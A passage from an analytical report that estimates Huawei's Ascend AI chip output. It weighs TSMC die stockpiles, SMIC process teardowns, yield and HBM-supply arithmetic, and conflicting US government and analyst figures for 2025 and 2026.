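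The teardown exposed the scheme but could not show the size of the stockpile. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported that government officials had told it TSMC made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei held all of them. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) summarises the report. Analysts later estimated nearly three million. The officials may have seen TSMC's order records, which would be much better evidence than any laboratory finding, but neither figure was published with supporting documents.

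Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, while other accounts report three million dies. Each 910C contains two dies, so three million would make at most 1.5 million 910Cs, and counting each die as a finished chip would double the estimated stockpile.

Tom's Hardware rejected part of the CSIS account at the time, writing that SMIC made the dies for both the 910B and the 910C, that the 910C had only one main die, and that TSMC had nothing to do with either chip. TechInsights had a 910C by August 2025, and in October it announced that TSMC had made the dies in several samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TechInsights also found HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the die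 was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and that TSMC had since halted production and sales.

So Huawei was putting TSMC dies into at least some 910Cs. How many is a separate question, and a handful of chips can't answer it. Suppose that a share *s* of all 910Cs contain TSMC dies and a laboratory picks *n* of them at random. The chance that every one contains TSMC dies is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times:

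**chance that all samples contain TSMC dies = sⁿ**

If TSMC made only 5 percent of the chips, a laboratory testing one chip would still get a TSMC result one time in twenty. By the same one-in-twenty standard, if every chip tested turns out to be from TSMC, testing two rules out only TSMC shares below about 22 percent, testing five rules out shares below 55 percent, and testing ten rules out shares below 74 percent.

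Real samples are less reliable than random ones because laboratories take whatever chips they can get, and several may come from the same shipment. Huawei's mix of suppliers also changes over time, since Huawei will use more SMIC dies as its fixed stock of TSMC dies runs down and SMIC's supply grows. A chip from mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence of who made the dies in chips from late 2026.

A single chip or phone can easily mislead analysts about who supplies its maker's memory. The Samsung and SK Hynix parts came from two different 910C samples, according to a forum copy of Bloomberg's report, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*. Of the 16 GB versions of Huawei's phones that Ahmad and Wagner bought, some had Samsung memory and others had CXMT's. A laboratory with only one phone could have concluded either that Huawei still depended on Korean memory or that it had switched to Chinese suppliers.

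The stockpile complicates any estimate of Chinese manufacturing based on Ascend sales. Every TSMC die in a 910C is one that SMIC didn't have to make. Sales could rise for a year while SMIC's output of AI dies stayed flat, or fall when the stockpile ran out even though SMIC was expanding.

### The Kirin 9030 and what followed

By late 2025, the question was whether SMIC could go beyond 7 nm without EUV machines. Observers thought the Kirin 9030 in Huawei's Mate 80 phones might be made on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of N+2, and SMIC had published no plans that would settle it. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that was still much less dense than the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung.

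Ahmad and Wagner reached the same conclusion about the process in June 2026. They compared it with TSMC's N6, a 6 nm process that uses EUV, by taking apart a cheap phone processor from the Taiwanese company MediaTek. The N+2 gate and wire spacings below are calculated from the percentage reductions they report.

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to gate | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
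| Height of a basic logic cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the finest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |

An official who saw only the wire spacing on SMIC's N+3 chips would rate the company far too highly. The finest wires are closer together than those on Intel's newest processors, which are 36 nm apart, but Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked, and the other measurements support their view. N+3 packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than N6 and 38 percent fewer than the densest version of Intel's process. SMIC needs quadruple patterning to make N+3 this dense, and the finished phone performs like an Android flagship from three years earlier.

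The agreement between the two laboratories is stronger evidence than the usual agreement among chip analysts because each laboratory made its own measurements. They are also direct competitors, and Ahmad and Wagner's report openly disparages TechInsights as a business, so neither has much reason to hide the other's mistakes.

Both can show that N+3 works for a phone processor of about 140 square millimetres. Whether it works for an AI die several times larger is a matter of judgement. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that N+3 will have low yields on such dies because the process is new and relies on DUV, and concludes that it won't be viable for making them. The prediction is reasonable, but it deserves less confidence than the accompanying teardown because nobody outside SMIC has measured those yields.

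Huawei has since changed the design in a way that makes teardowns harder to interpret. The Chinese video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice open the Kirin 9050 Pro, the processor in the Mate 90 Pro Max. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes two dies bonded face to face, an N+3 die for most of the computing and an N+2 die for memory and connections. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Each phone now uses silicon from two SMIC lines, so an analyst who counts one die per phone will underestimate how many wafers phones use. Stacking also inflates Huawei's density figures, which count transistors per unit of package area. By that measure, two layers of an older process can match one layer of a newer one.

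### Machines still in the laboratory

All of these findings came after the product was on the market. The delay can be a day for a phone, but it is longer for AI chips, which go to data centres. CSIS described packaging losses on the 910C in March 2025, five months before TechInsights announced that it had one to examine. If a chipmaking machine has not yet made a chip, there is no chip to take apart, so the public depends on insiders and on what companies choose to show.

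The most important example is China's attempt to build its own EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year and was testing it. Former ASML engineers had built the machine, which filled nearly a whole factory floor, by reverse-engineering ASML's designs. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* quotes the report's sourcing as "two people with knowledge of the project". Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) adds that the engineers worked under fake names and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* gives the target for a working chip as 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

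If the report is right, the prototype existed for most of a year before the public heard of it. By August 2026 it had made no chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

American officials have a different worry, that China has obtained a finished ASML machine. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised this with ASML's leaders in several meetings in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*. ASML answered with a document listing 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. ASML can detect when a machine loses its connection, and says customers can't move one without its help. For the 26 decommissioned machines, the assurance presumably depends on ASML's records, since a switched-off machine sends no data. The Commerce Department didn't respond when Bloomberg asked whether it had any evidence, so the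 public can't tell whether Lutnick was relying on intelligence or suspicion.

Company records can sometimes support an anonymous account. One source told Reuters that Aishengna was making immersion scanners, and Reuters found that the company shared a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng, a startup known to be testing such a machine (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The shared address makes the link between the two companies more credible, but it isn't evidence of how well the machines work.

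Exhibitions give a little more technical detail. In the autumn of 2026 Landau Flint, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University and whose backers include SMIC's investment arm, showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. The Russian report *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) gives the company's own figures, which are that its smaller model produces more than 15 watts of EUV light and runs continuously for over 100 hours. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts. Staff at the stand expected series production to take three to five years. The light source is one of three main parts of an EUV machine.

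Even if China had a working EUV machine, its chips might not be easy to identify as EUV-made under a microscope. Ahmad and Wagner say they can tell double from quadruple patterning in their cross-sections, but not which wavelength of light was used. Quadruple patterning leaves small, regular differences in the width of neighbouring wires, and the two found these differences on N+3. If a later SMIC chip had wires just as close together without that pattern, it would be strong evidence of EUV, given the limit on how close together a single DUV exposure can print wires.

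## From wafers to finished AI chips

To turn an estimate of SMIC's wafers into an estimate of Huawei's AI chips, an analyst needs to know how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of those dies work, and how many chips survive packaging. The analyst can calculate the first number from the dimensions of the wafer and die, but must estimate the other two from leaks and inference.

### Dies on a wafer

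Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so some of the wafer's edge always goes to waste. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on chip design, gives a common approximation, in which D is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die:

**dies per wafer = πD × (D ÷ 4A − 1 ÷ √(2A))**

Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by the 665 mm² of an Ascend 910C die gives 106 dies, and the square-root term in the formula subtracts 26 for dies lost at the edge, leaving 80. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* also gets roughly 80, by counting how many die-sized rectangles fit inside the wafer. Morgan Stanley uses 78, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The choice between 78 and 80 changes the final estimate by less than 3 percent.

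### Yield and die size

A die can fail because a speck of dust or a misprinted line lands in the wrong place. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies that escape them depends only on the die's area and the defect density, which is the average number of defects per square centimetre:

**yield = e^(−die area × defect density)**

At 0.18 defects per cm², an Ascend die of 6.65 cm² has 1.2 defects on average, and about 30 percent of the dies have none. A phone processor of 1.07 cm², the size of the one in the Mate 60 Pro, has 0.19 defects on average, and about 82 percent have none. The same line, running equally well, therefore has a much lower yield on the larger die, so a leaked yield means very little without the die size.

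TSMC's yields fit this pattern. CSIS reports that Nvidia's large processors had a yield of about 41.5 percent when Nvidia moved them to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, while Apple's A12 phone chip had a yield above 90 percent at roughly the same defect rate. If the Apple die had a tenth of the Nvidia die's area, the formula would give it a yield of 92 percent.

The figures for SMIC fit less well. CSIS's sources put the yield at about 20 percent for Ascend dies and somewhere between 50 and 70 percent for phone processors. Starting from 70 percent on a 107 mm² phone die, the formula gives only 11 percent for an Ascend die, and starting from 50 percent it gives about 1 percent. Part of the explanation may be that defects cluster. Several often land on the same die, which was lost anyway, and leave its neighbours clean. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet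 Architectures* (2026) prefers a formula that allows for this, and *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) gives it in the following form, where a smaller c means stronger clustering:

**yield = (1 + die area × defect density ÷ c)^(−c)**

With c set at 3, a 70 percent yield on phone chips implies an 18 percent yield on Ascend chips, close to the figure CSIS heard. The choice of formula matters most to analysts who know only the phone chip yield and must extrapolate to a die six times as large.

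Sources can also define a working die differently. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40 percent. CSIS's sources said it was still 20 percent, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that run but perform below specification. Nvidia finds buyers for such dies, but Huawei's customers want few of them. Later in 2025 Morgan Stanley used 30 percent, and so did another bank, Mizuho, according to Saleem, in *Mizuho*. The published summaries don't explain how either bank got the number, so the two may share a source.

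### The Ascend 910C worked through

If 30 percent of the 80 dies on a wafer work, 24 are usable. Each 910C needs two, so a wafer supplies enough for 12 chips. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging, which leaves about 9 finished chips per wafer.

At that rate, Huawei would need about 22,000 wafers, or 1,850 a month, to make 200,000 chips, the most that BIS said it could make in 2025. A line running 20,000 wafers a month could make about 2.2 million chips a year. The table repeats the calculation for yields half as high and 1.5 times as high.

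| | 15% yield | 30% yield | 45% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per cm² | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Yield of a 107 mm² phone die on the same line | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| Working Ascend dies per wafer | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Finished 910Cs per wafer | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Wafers a month needed for 200,000 chips a year | 3,700 | 1,850 | 1,230 |
| Chips a year from 20,000 wafers a month | 1.1 million | 2.2 million | 3.2 million |

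Even at a 15 percent yield, making 200,000 chips would use less than a fifth of SMIC's advanced capacity, by the lowest public estimate. If the official figure is right, either SMIC gave Ascend very few wafers or something other than wafer supply limited Huawei's production.

The arithmetic is also useful for checking published claims. Patel and colleagues wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* puts output from the same number of wafers a month at several million chips a year, which is plausible.

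Forecasts depend heavily on how fast yield improves. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to run 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025 and at most 18,000 by 2027, with yield rising from 30 to 70 percent. Together these assumptions increase the number of working dies sixfold, and higher yield accounts for almost half of that growth. CSIS gives two reasons to expect yield to improve, which are that engineers learn from each batch and that SMIC had obtained more tools. It also notes that a shortage of inspection equipment had been keeping yields down.

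The calculation assumes that Huawei tests dies before packaging and uses only good ones. If it packaged them untested, both dies in a chip would work only 9 percent of the time at 30 percent yield, and a wafer would give fewer than 3 finished chips instead of 9. For this reason, *Chiplet Actuary* warns against simply multiplying the yields of each stage when a package contains several dies.

The result also applies only to the 910C. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer, and at 0.18 defects per cm² about 48 percent would work, so a wafer would give about 26 finished chips. An analyst who kept using 9 chips per wafer would underestimate output by almost two-thirds. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to get more chips from each wafer, because it now relies more on SMIC. But SMIC makes the 950 on N+3,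 which may well have more defects. At twice the defect density, a wafer would give about 13 chips.

### Memory and packaging as limits

Because a 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM, the full calculation is:

**finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packages the plants can assemble)**

Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that memory was the smallest of the three for Huawei. By their count, China had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, mostly from Samsung. About 7 million of those arrived in December 2024, after BIS announced its controls on HBM but before companies had to comply. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected China's own memory makers to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 or perhaps 300,000 chips. They calculated that Huawei could build more than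 5 million chips if it could get memory for every die SMIC could make.

China's negotiating position supports them. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

The 1.6 million figure is still a little too high. When packaging fails, the memory attached to the chip is normally lost too, and Epoch AI accounts for this loss when estimating how much memory American chip designers use. If Huawei's packaging yield is 75 percent, 13 million stacks make 1.2 million finished chips and 2 million stacks make fewer than 190,000.

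Estimates of China's own HBM output also differ widely. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* puts it at about 7 million units in 2026, enough for about 600,000 chips at eight stacks each and a 70 percent packaging yield. The article calls these units "dies", but its arithmetic works only if they are stacks. Each stack contains eight or more memory dies, so a model that treated the figure as dies would arrive at fewer than 80,000 chips.

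Far less is public about packaging plants. Epoch AI models memory as the limit on Huawei's production through 2028, and says its figures for domestic output become upper bounds if packaging or logic runs short first. The limit can move quickly. The four largest American chip designers used about 98 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity at the end of 2024. A year later, after TSMC had expanded that capacity, they used 84 percent of it, but were taking 97 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory. They used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced logic wafers in 2025.

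### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up Huawei's sources of memory to reach a median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips made in 2026. It also converts each group of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the 950 performs about 1,000 trillion. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, which are about 800 trillion for the 910C and 989 trillion for the H100.

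| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably made in China | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.81 | 348,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
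| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 888,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, so the conversion is easy to reproduce. It counts the 950PR and the 950DT as equal, even though the 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast.

The evidence behind the four rows varies a great deal. The 750,000 950PRs come from a press report of Huawei's shipping plan. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. This is weak confirmation, because half of Epoch AI's total already comes from Huawei's reported plan.

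The 910C row starts from the 13 million stockpiled stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million, and that 80 percent of chips survive packaging. At that rate, each finished 910B, which has four stacks, used up five, and each finished 910C used up ten. Huawei had already made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which took 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 was used in place of some stockpiled stacks, which left enough for another 150,000 chips and brings the row to 430,000.

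The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in the inputs change it a lot. If Huawei got 90 percent of the stacks, enough would remain for 410,000 chips instead of 280,000. If packaging yield was 70 percent, more memory would have been wasted, leaving enough for only 150,000 chips.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative. It looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that analysts suspect of smuggling, treated any monthly revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted that revenue to memory capacity at $15 per gigabyte. This method would also count a jump in legitimate sales as smuggling.

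Estimates of Chinese-made HBM depend most on timing. Epoch AI starts from a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It treats the 30,000 as the rate CXMT reaches in December, not the average for the year, and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when the line was much smaller than in December. These two assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters.

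### Ranges instead of single numbers

Because so many inputs are uncertain, modellers usually run the calculation many times with different values, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In its study of American chip designers, Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. On each run, the computer picks a value for every input, favouring those near the most likely one, and calculates the result. Epoch AI then reports the median and the range that holds the middle 90 percent of results. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses ranges for defect density and clustering to calculate how many working chips a given budget will buy at a chosen level of confidence.

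A small version can be done by hand. Suppose that SMIC gives Ascend 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 wafers a month, that die yield is 15, 30 or 45 percent, and that packaging yield is 60, 75 or 90 percent, with every value equally likely. The 27 combinations range from 430,000 to 5.8 million chips a year, or from 540,000 to 4.9 million without the lowest and highest. The median is 1.7 million, below the 2.2 million that the middle values give, because multiplying uncertain numbers produces many fairly low results and a few very high ones.

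The example treats the inputs as independent, as Epoch AI's simulation does, but some of them probably move together. A fab that runs more wafers improves its yield faster, and a shortage of inspection tools limits both capacity and yield. In the example, wafers and die yield are both at their lowest in one case out of nine. If they always moved together, both would be at their lowest in one case out of three, and very low and very high results would be much more common. A simulation that ignores such links gives too narrow a range.

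Wafers and die yield matter most in this example because nothing else limits output, but they may not matter at all once memory is the limit. The chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would need about 7,400 SMIC wafers a month at 0.18 defects per cm², and about 13,200 at the defect density that halves the 910C's yield to 15 percent. Both figures are below the 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month that public evidence supports for SMIC, although phone chips also need some of that capacity. The next table changes one of Epoch AI's inputs at a time.

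| Change | Effect on the total of 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|
| Drop both timing assumptions for Chinese HBM | +720,000 |
| Huawei ships half as many 950PRs as planned | −375,000 |
| No smuggled HBM in 2025 or 2026 | −230,000 |
| Huawei got 90% of the stockpiled HBM, not 80% | +130,000 |
| SMIC's 910C yield is 15%, not 30% | None, if SMIC has the wafers to spare |

Despite this uncertainty, the estimates clearly show that Huawei can't match Nvidia this year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which puts Huawei's share at just under 4 percent, and at most 6 percent across Epoch AI's range. But the estimates are too uncertain to show whether Huawei can supply China's largest AI companies, because half a million chips more or fewer could decide that.

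Modellers can check parts of the method against American companies' published accounts, but Huawei publishes nothing similar for its Ascend chips. Nvidia, for example, wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips after Washington restricted their sale in April 2025. Epoch AI divided that sum by its own estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agreed with separate reports.

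Sampling also can't correct a model that leaves something out. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They knew that Huawei could use slower memory, but thought it unsuitable for leading language models or for running them at large scale. Huawei then built the 950PR around such memory and aimed it at reading the user's prompt, the stage of running a model that needs memory speed least. A wider range of values for HBM supply would not have accounted for those 750,000 chips.

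## The 200,000-chip estimate and its rivals

In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave a rare public estimate of Huawei's output, telling Congress that the company could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Several outside estimates were around four times as high. Six months later, according to one anonymous source, officials expected that Huawei could make a few million in 2026.

### What Kessler was asked

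Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the first to use the 200,000 figure, in testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee in early June, as evidence that export controls were slowing China. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), he meant advanced chips such as those used in AI training or smartphones. The figure is too low to include phone chips, because Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, many with 7 nm processors from SMIC.

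On 12 June BIS head Jeffrey Kessler appeared before the South and Central Asia subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The hearing, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025), was mainly about the bureau's budget. Kessler asked for $303 million, which he called the largest investment in the bureau's history, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

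The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, asked whether Lutnick's 200,000 was the government's formal figure, and whether it meant Huawei's advanced AI chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler answered that the government expected that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. Zafar describes the exchange in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, and the quotation comes from a Reuters report, *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Another member, Ami Bera, called the figure "a surprisingly small number". Kessler warned against "a false sense of security", because China was spending heavily and catching up quickly.

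His answer was an upper limit for one company, one product line and one year. He gave no method, source or confidence level, and he did not say whether he was counting chips with foreign dies or foreign memory.

People who repeated the figure soon changed its meaning. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarised the hearing, reported that Kessler had affirmed that China's production should reach 200,000, turning a ceiling for Huawei into a forecast for the country. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote in July that Huawei could make "about 200,000 advanced chips" (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). In a second committee letter, dated 25 August, he described the 200,000 as chips that Huawei could manufacture "indigenously". Kessler had not used that word, and it greatly changes what the figure means.

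### The other figures for 2025

Two rival estimates were already public when Kessler testified. According to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, industry sources told CSIS in March that Huawei might have enough dies for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. In May the bank Mizuho predicted that Huawei would ship 700,000 chips across the Ascend 910 series, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

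In September Patel and colleagues put shipments at 805,000 for 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024, and called the reported 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Later that month Bloomberg, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, reported that the company had told customers it would have 200,000 910Cs to sell by the end of the year, with about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects (carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*).

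In a report to the government that The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a December paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, used a middle scenario of 400,000 and a high one of 800,000. Most recently, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips that year, twice the 2025 total. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* summarises that report in Chinese.

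| Published | Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CSIS, in Zafar | 750,000 | 910Cs that Huawei's dies could supply after packaging losses, not tied to one year |
| May 2025 | Mizuho, in TechNode | 700,000 | Ascend 910-series chips shipped |
| Early June 2025 | Lutnick, in TrendForce | 200,000 | Advanced chips that China can make |
| 12 June 2025 | Kessler | 200,000 or fewer | Huawei's capacity to make Ascends |
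| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascends shipped, with TSMC or SMIC dies; 653,000 are 910Cs |
| September 2025 | Huawei's plans, in Gulf News | 300,000 | 910Cs only; up to 1 million dies for all Ascends |
| 2025 | Nvidia, in The Wire China | 1 million | AI chips that Huawei would sell |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 400,000 or 800,000 | 910Cs made, in two scenarios |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascends produced |
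| July 2026 | Wall Street Journal, in UDN | About 750,000 | AI chips shipped, calculated as half the 2026 figure |

Six of the ten sources give 700,000 or more, but they are not all independent. Epoch AI says its Huawei volumes "directly synthesize volume estimates from third-party analysts". Nvidia did no modelling of its own and cited CSIS, SemiAnalysis and several Wall Street firms, including Morgan Stanley.

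Huawei's revenue is a rough check that doesn't depend on the chip analysts. Tom's Hardware puts the company's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion for 2025 and an expected $12 billion for 2026. If Huawei had sold 200,000 chips in 2025, each would have brought in $37,500, close to the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. If it sold 800,000, the average was about $9,400 per chip, and sales of 1.5 million in 2026 would bring in $8,000 per chip. The revenue may include servers and networking, and it leaves out chips that Huawei kept. Even so, 200,000 is very unlikely to be Huawei's total Ascend sales for 2025.

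### Possible reasons for the gap

The gap is harder to explain because the lower figure is for capacity and the higher one is for shipments. Capacity normally limits production, so a company able to make 200,000 chips could ship 800,000 only by selling a large stock left over from earlier years. Gulf News describes a persistent shortage of 910Cs, which makes a stock that large unlikely.

Confusion between dies and chips could explain a factor of two at most, because a 910C contains two dies. The estimates differ by a factor of four, and those near 800,000 already count finished chips. Counting dies does help reconcile Huawei's plan for 300,000 910Cs with Mizuho's forecast of 700,000 chips in total. The 910Cs would use 600,000 dies, leaving up to 400,000 of Huawei's million dies for other Ascends. The 910B has one die, so the plan allows for as many as 700,000 chips.

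Moolenaar's word "indigenously" suggests a better explanation. If officials counted only chips with dies made by SMIC, they left out everything that Huawei built from the TSMC stockpile. The chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 contain roughly 2 million dies, if nearly all the 2024 chips were 910Bs. If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million dies, and TSMC made about 2.9 million. The stockpile could therefore have supplied nearly every Ascend shipped in those two years, and SMIC's dies could have gone into fewer than 200,000 finished chips.

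This would reconcile the totals, but not the two views of SMIC. Kessler spoke of capacity. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though they thought Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all. They considered 200,000 too low partly because SMIC could make more than that with a small share of its advanced lines.

Officials knew about the TSMC dies. In April 2025, two months before the hearing, Reuters reported that TSMC might face a fine of $1 billion or more after an American investigation. If the 200,000 estimate excludes the stockpile, officials probably left it out on purpose.

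Memory doesn't explain the low figure. The 13 million HBM stacks China had bought abroad were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and Huawei could draw on most of them. If officials had counted only chips with Chinese memory, their estimate should have been far below 200,000, because CXMT had shipped little HBM by September 2025.

Finally, officials may have seen the same plan as Huawei's customers, who were expecting exactly 200,000 910Cs. Kessler's remark that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China is consistent with this. But he was speaking of Ascend chips in general, and the matching figures may be a coincidence.

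### A forecast that changed years

McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough memory. SemiAnalysis's September report, by Patel and colleagues, gives 805,000 finished chips for 2025. Its range of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026 and covers only the 910Cs that Huawei could build with memory from CXMT. McGuire appears to have applied the 2026 forecast to 2025.

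The original is easy to misread because one sentence describes Huawei's production growing "from 805k this year to 1,175k in 2025", although "this year" was 2025. In context, 1,175,000 is clearly the number of chips Huawei could have made in 2025 with enough memory.

The slip makes SemiAnalysis seem to confirm the Commerce Department's figure, which the firm had rejected. It also led McGuire to describe 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, when Patel and colleagues had published almost the same total three months earlier. His scenario is slightly more generous to Huawei than theirs, because it assumes that all 800,000 were 910Cs. If each 910B counts as half a 910C, their total is equivalent to about 730,000 910Cs. McGuire's main conclusion, that Huawei is far behind Nvidia, therefore still holds.

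### "A few million" and the H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a 25 percent fee going to the government. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported the reasoning the next day, citing one person familiar with the deliberations. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market and overwhelming Huawei. They chose the H200 partly because they calculated that American customers would still have an 18-month advantage in the chips they could buy.

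Two findings about Huawei supported the choice. Officials had concluded that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses more advanced chips than the H200. They had also concluded, according to Bloomberg's source, that Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compares this with Huawei's own reported plan of 600,000.

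| Published | Source | Figure for 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Huawei could build with CXMT's memory |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | More than 5 million | 910Cs, if Huawei had enough memory for every die |
| September 2025 | Huawei's plans, in Gulf News | 700,000 | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip |
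| 2025 | Nvidia, in The Wire China | More than 700,000 | 910Cs that SMIC would have made by the end of 2026 |
| December 2025 | US officials, in Bloomberg | "A few million" | 910Cs that Huawei could make |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 1 million or 2 million | Ascends made, half 910C and half 950, in two scenarios |
| July 2026 | Wall Street Journal, in UDN | 1.5 million | AI chips shipped |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Ascends produced, of which 430,000 are 910Cs |

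The December figure exceeds even Nvidia's forecast. The company expected SMIC to be making 50,000 910Cs a month by the end of 2026, a rate of 600,000 a year, which matches Huawei's plan. Nvidia's forecast of several million chips from SMIC was for 2027 and for the weaker 910B.

Three million 910Cs would need 24 million stacks of HBM, even without any losses in packaging. That is almost twice what China had ever obtained from abroad. The officials' figure makes more sense as an estimate of the dies that SMIC could supply. If that is what they meant, they gave the White House a number that did not account for HBM supply, the main limit on Huawei's output.

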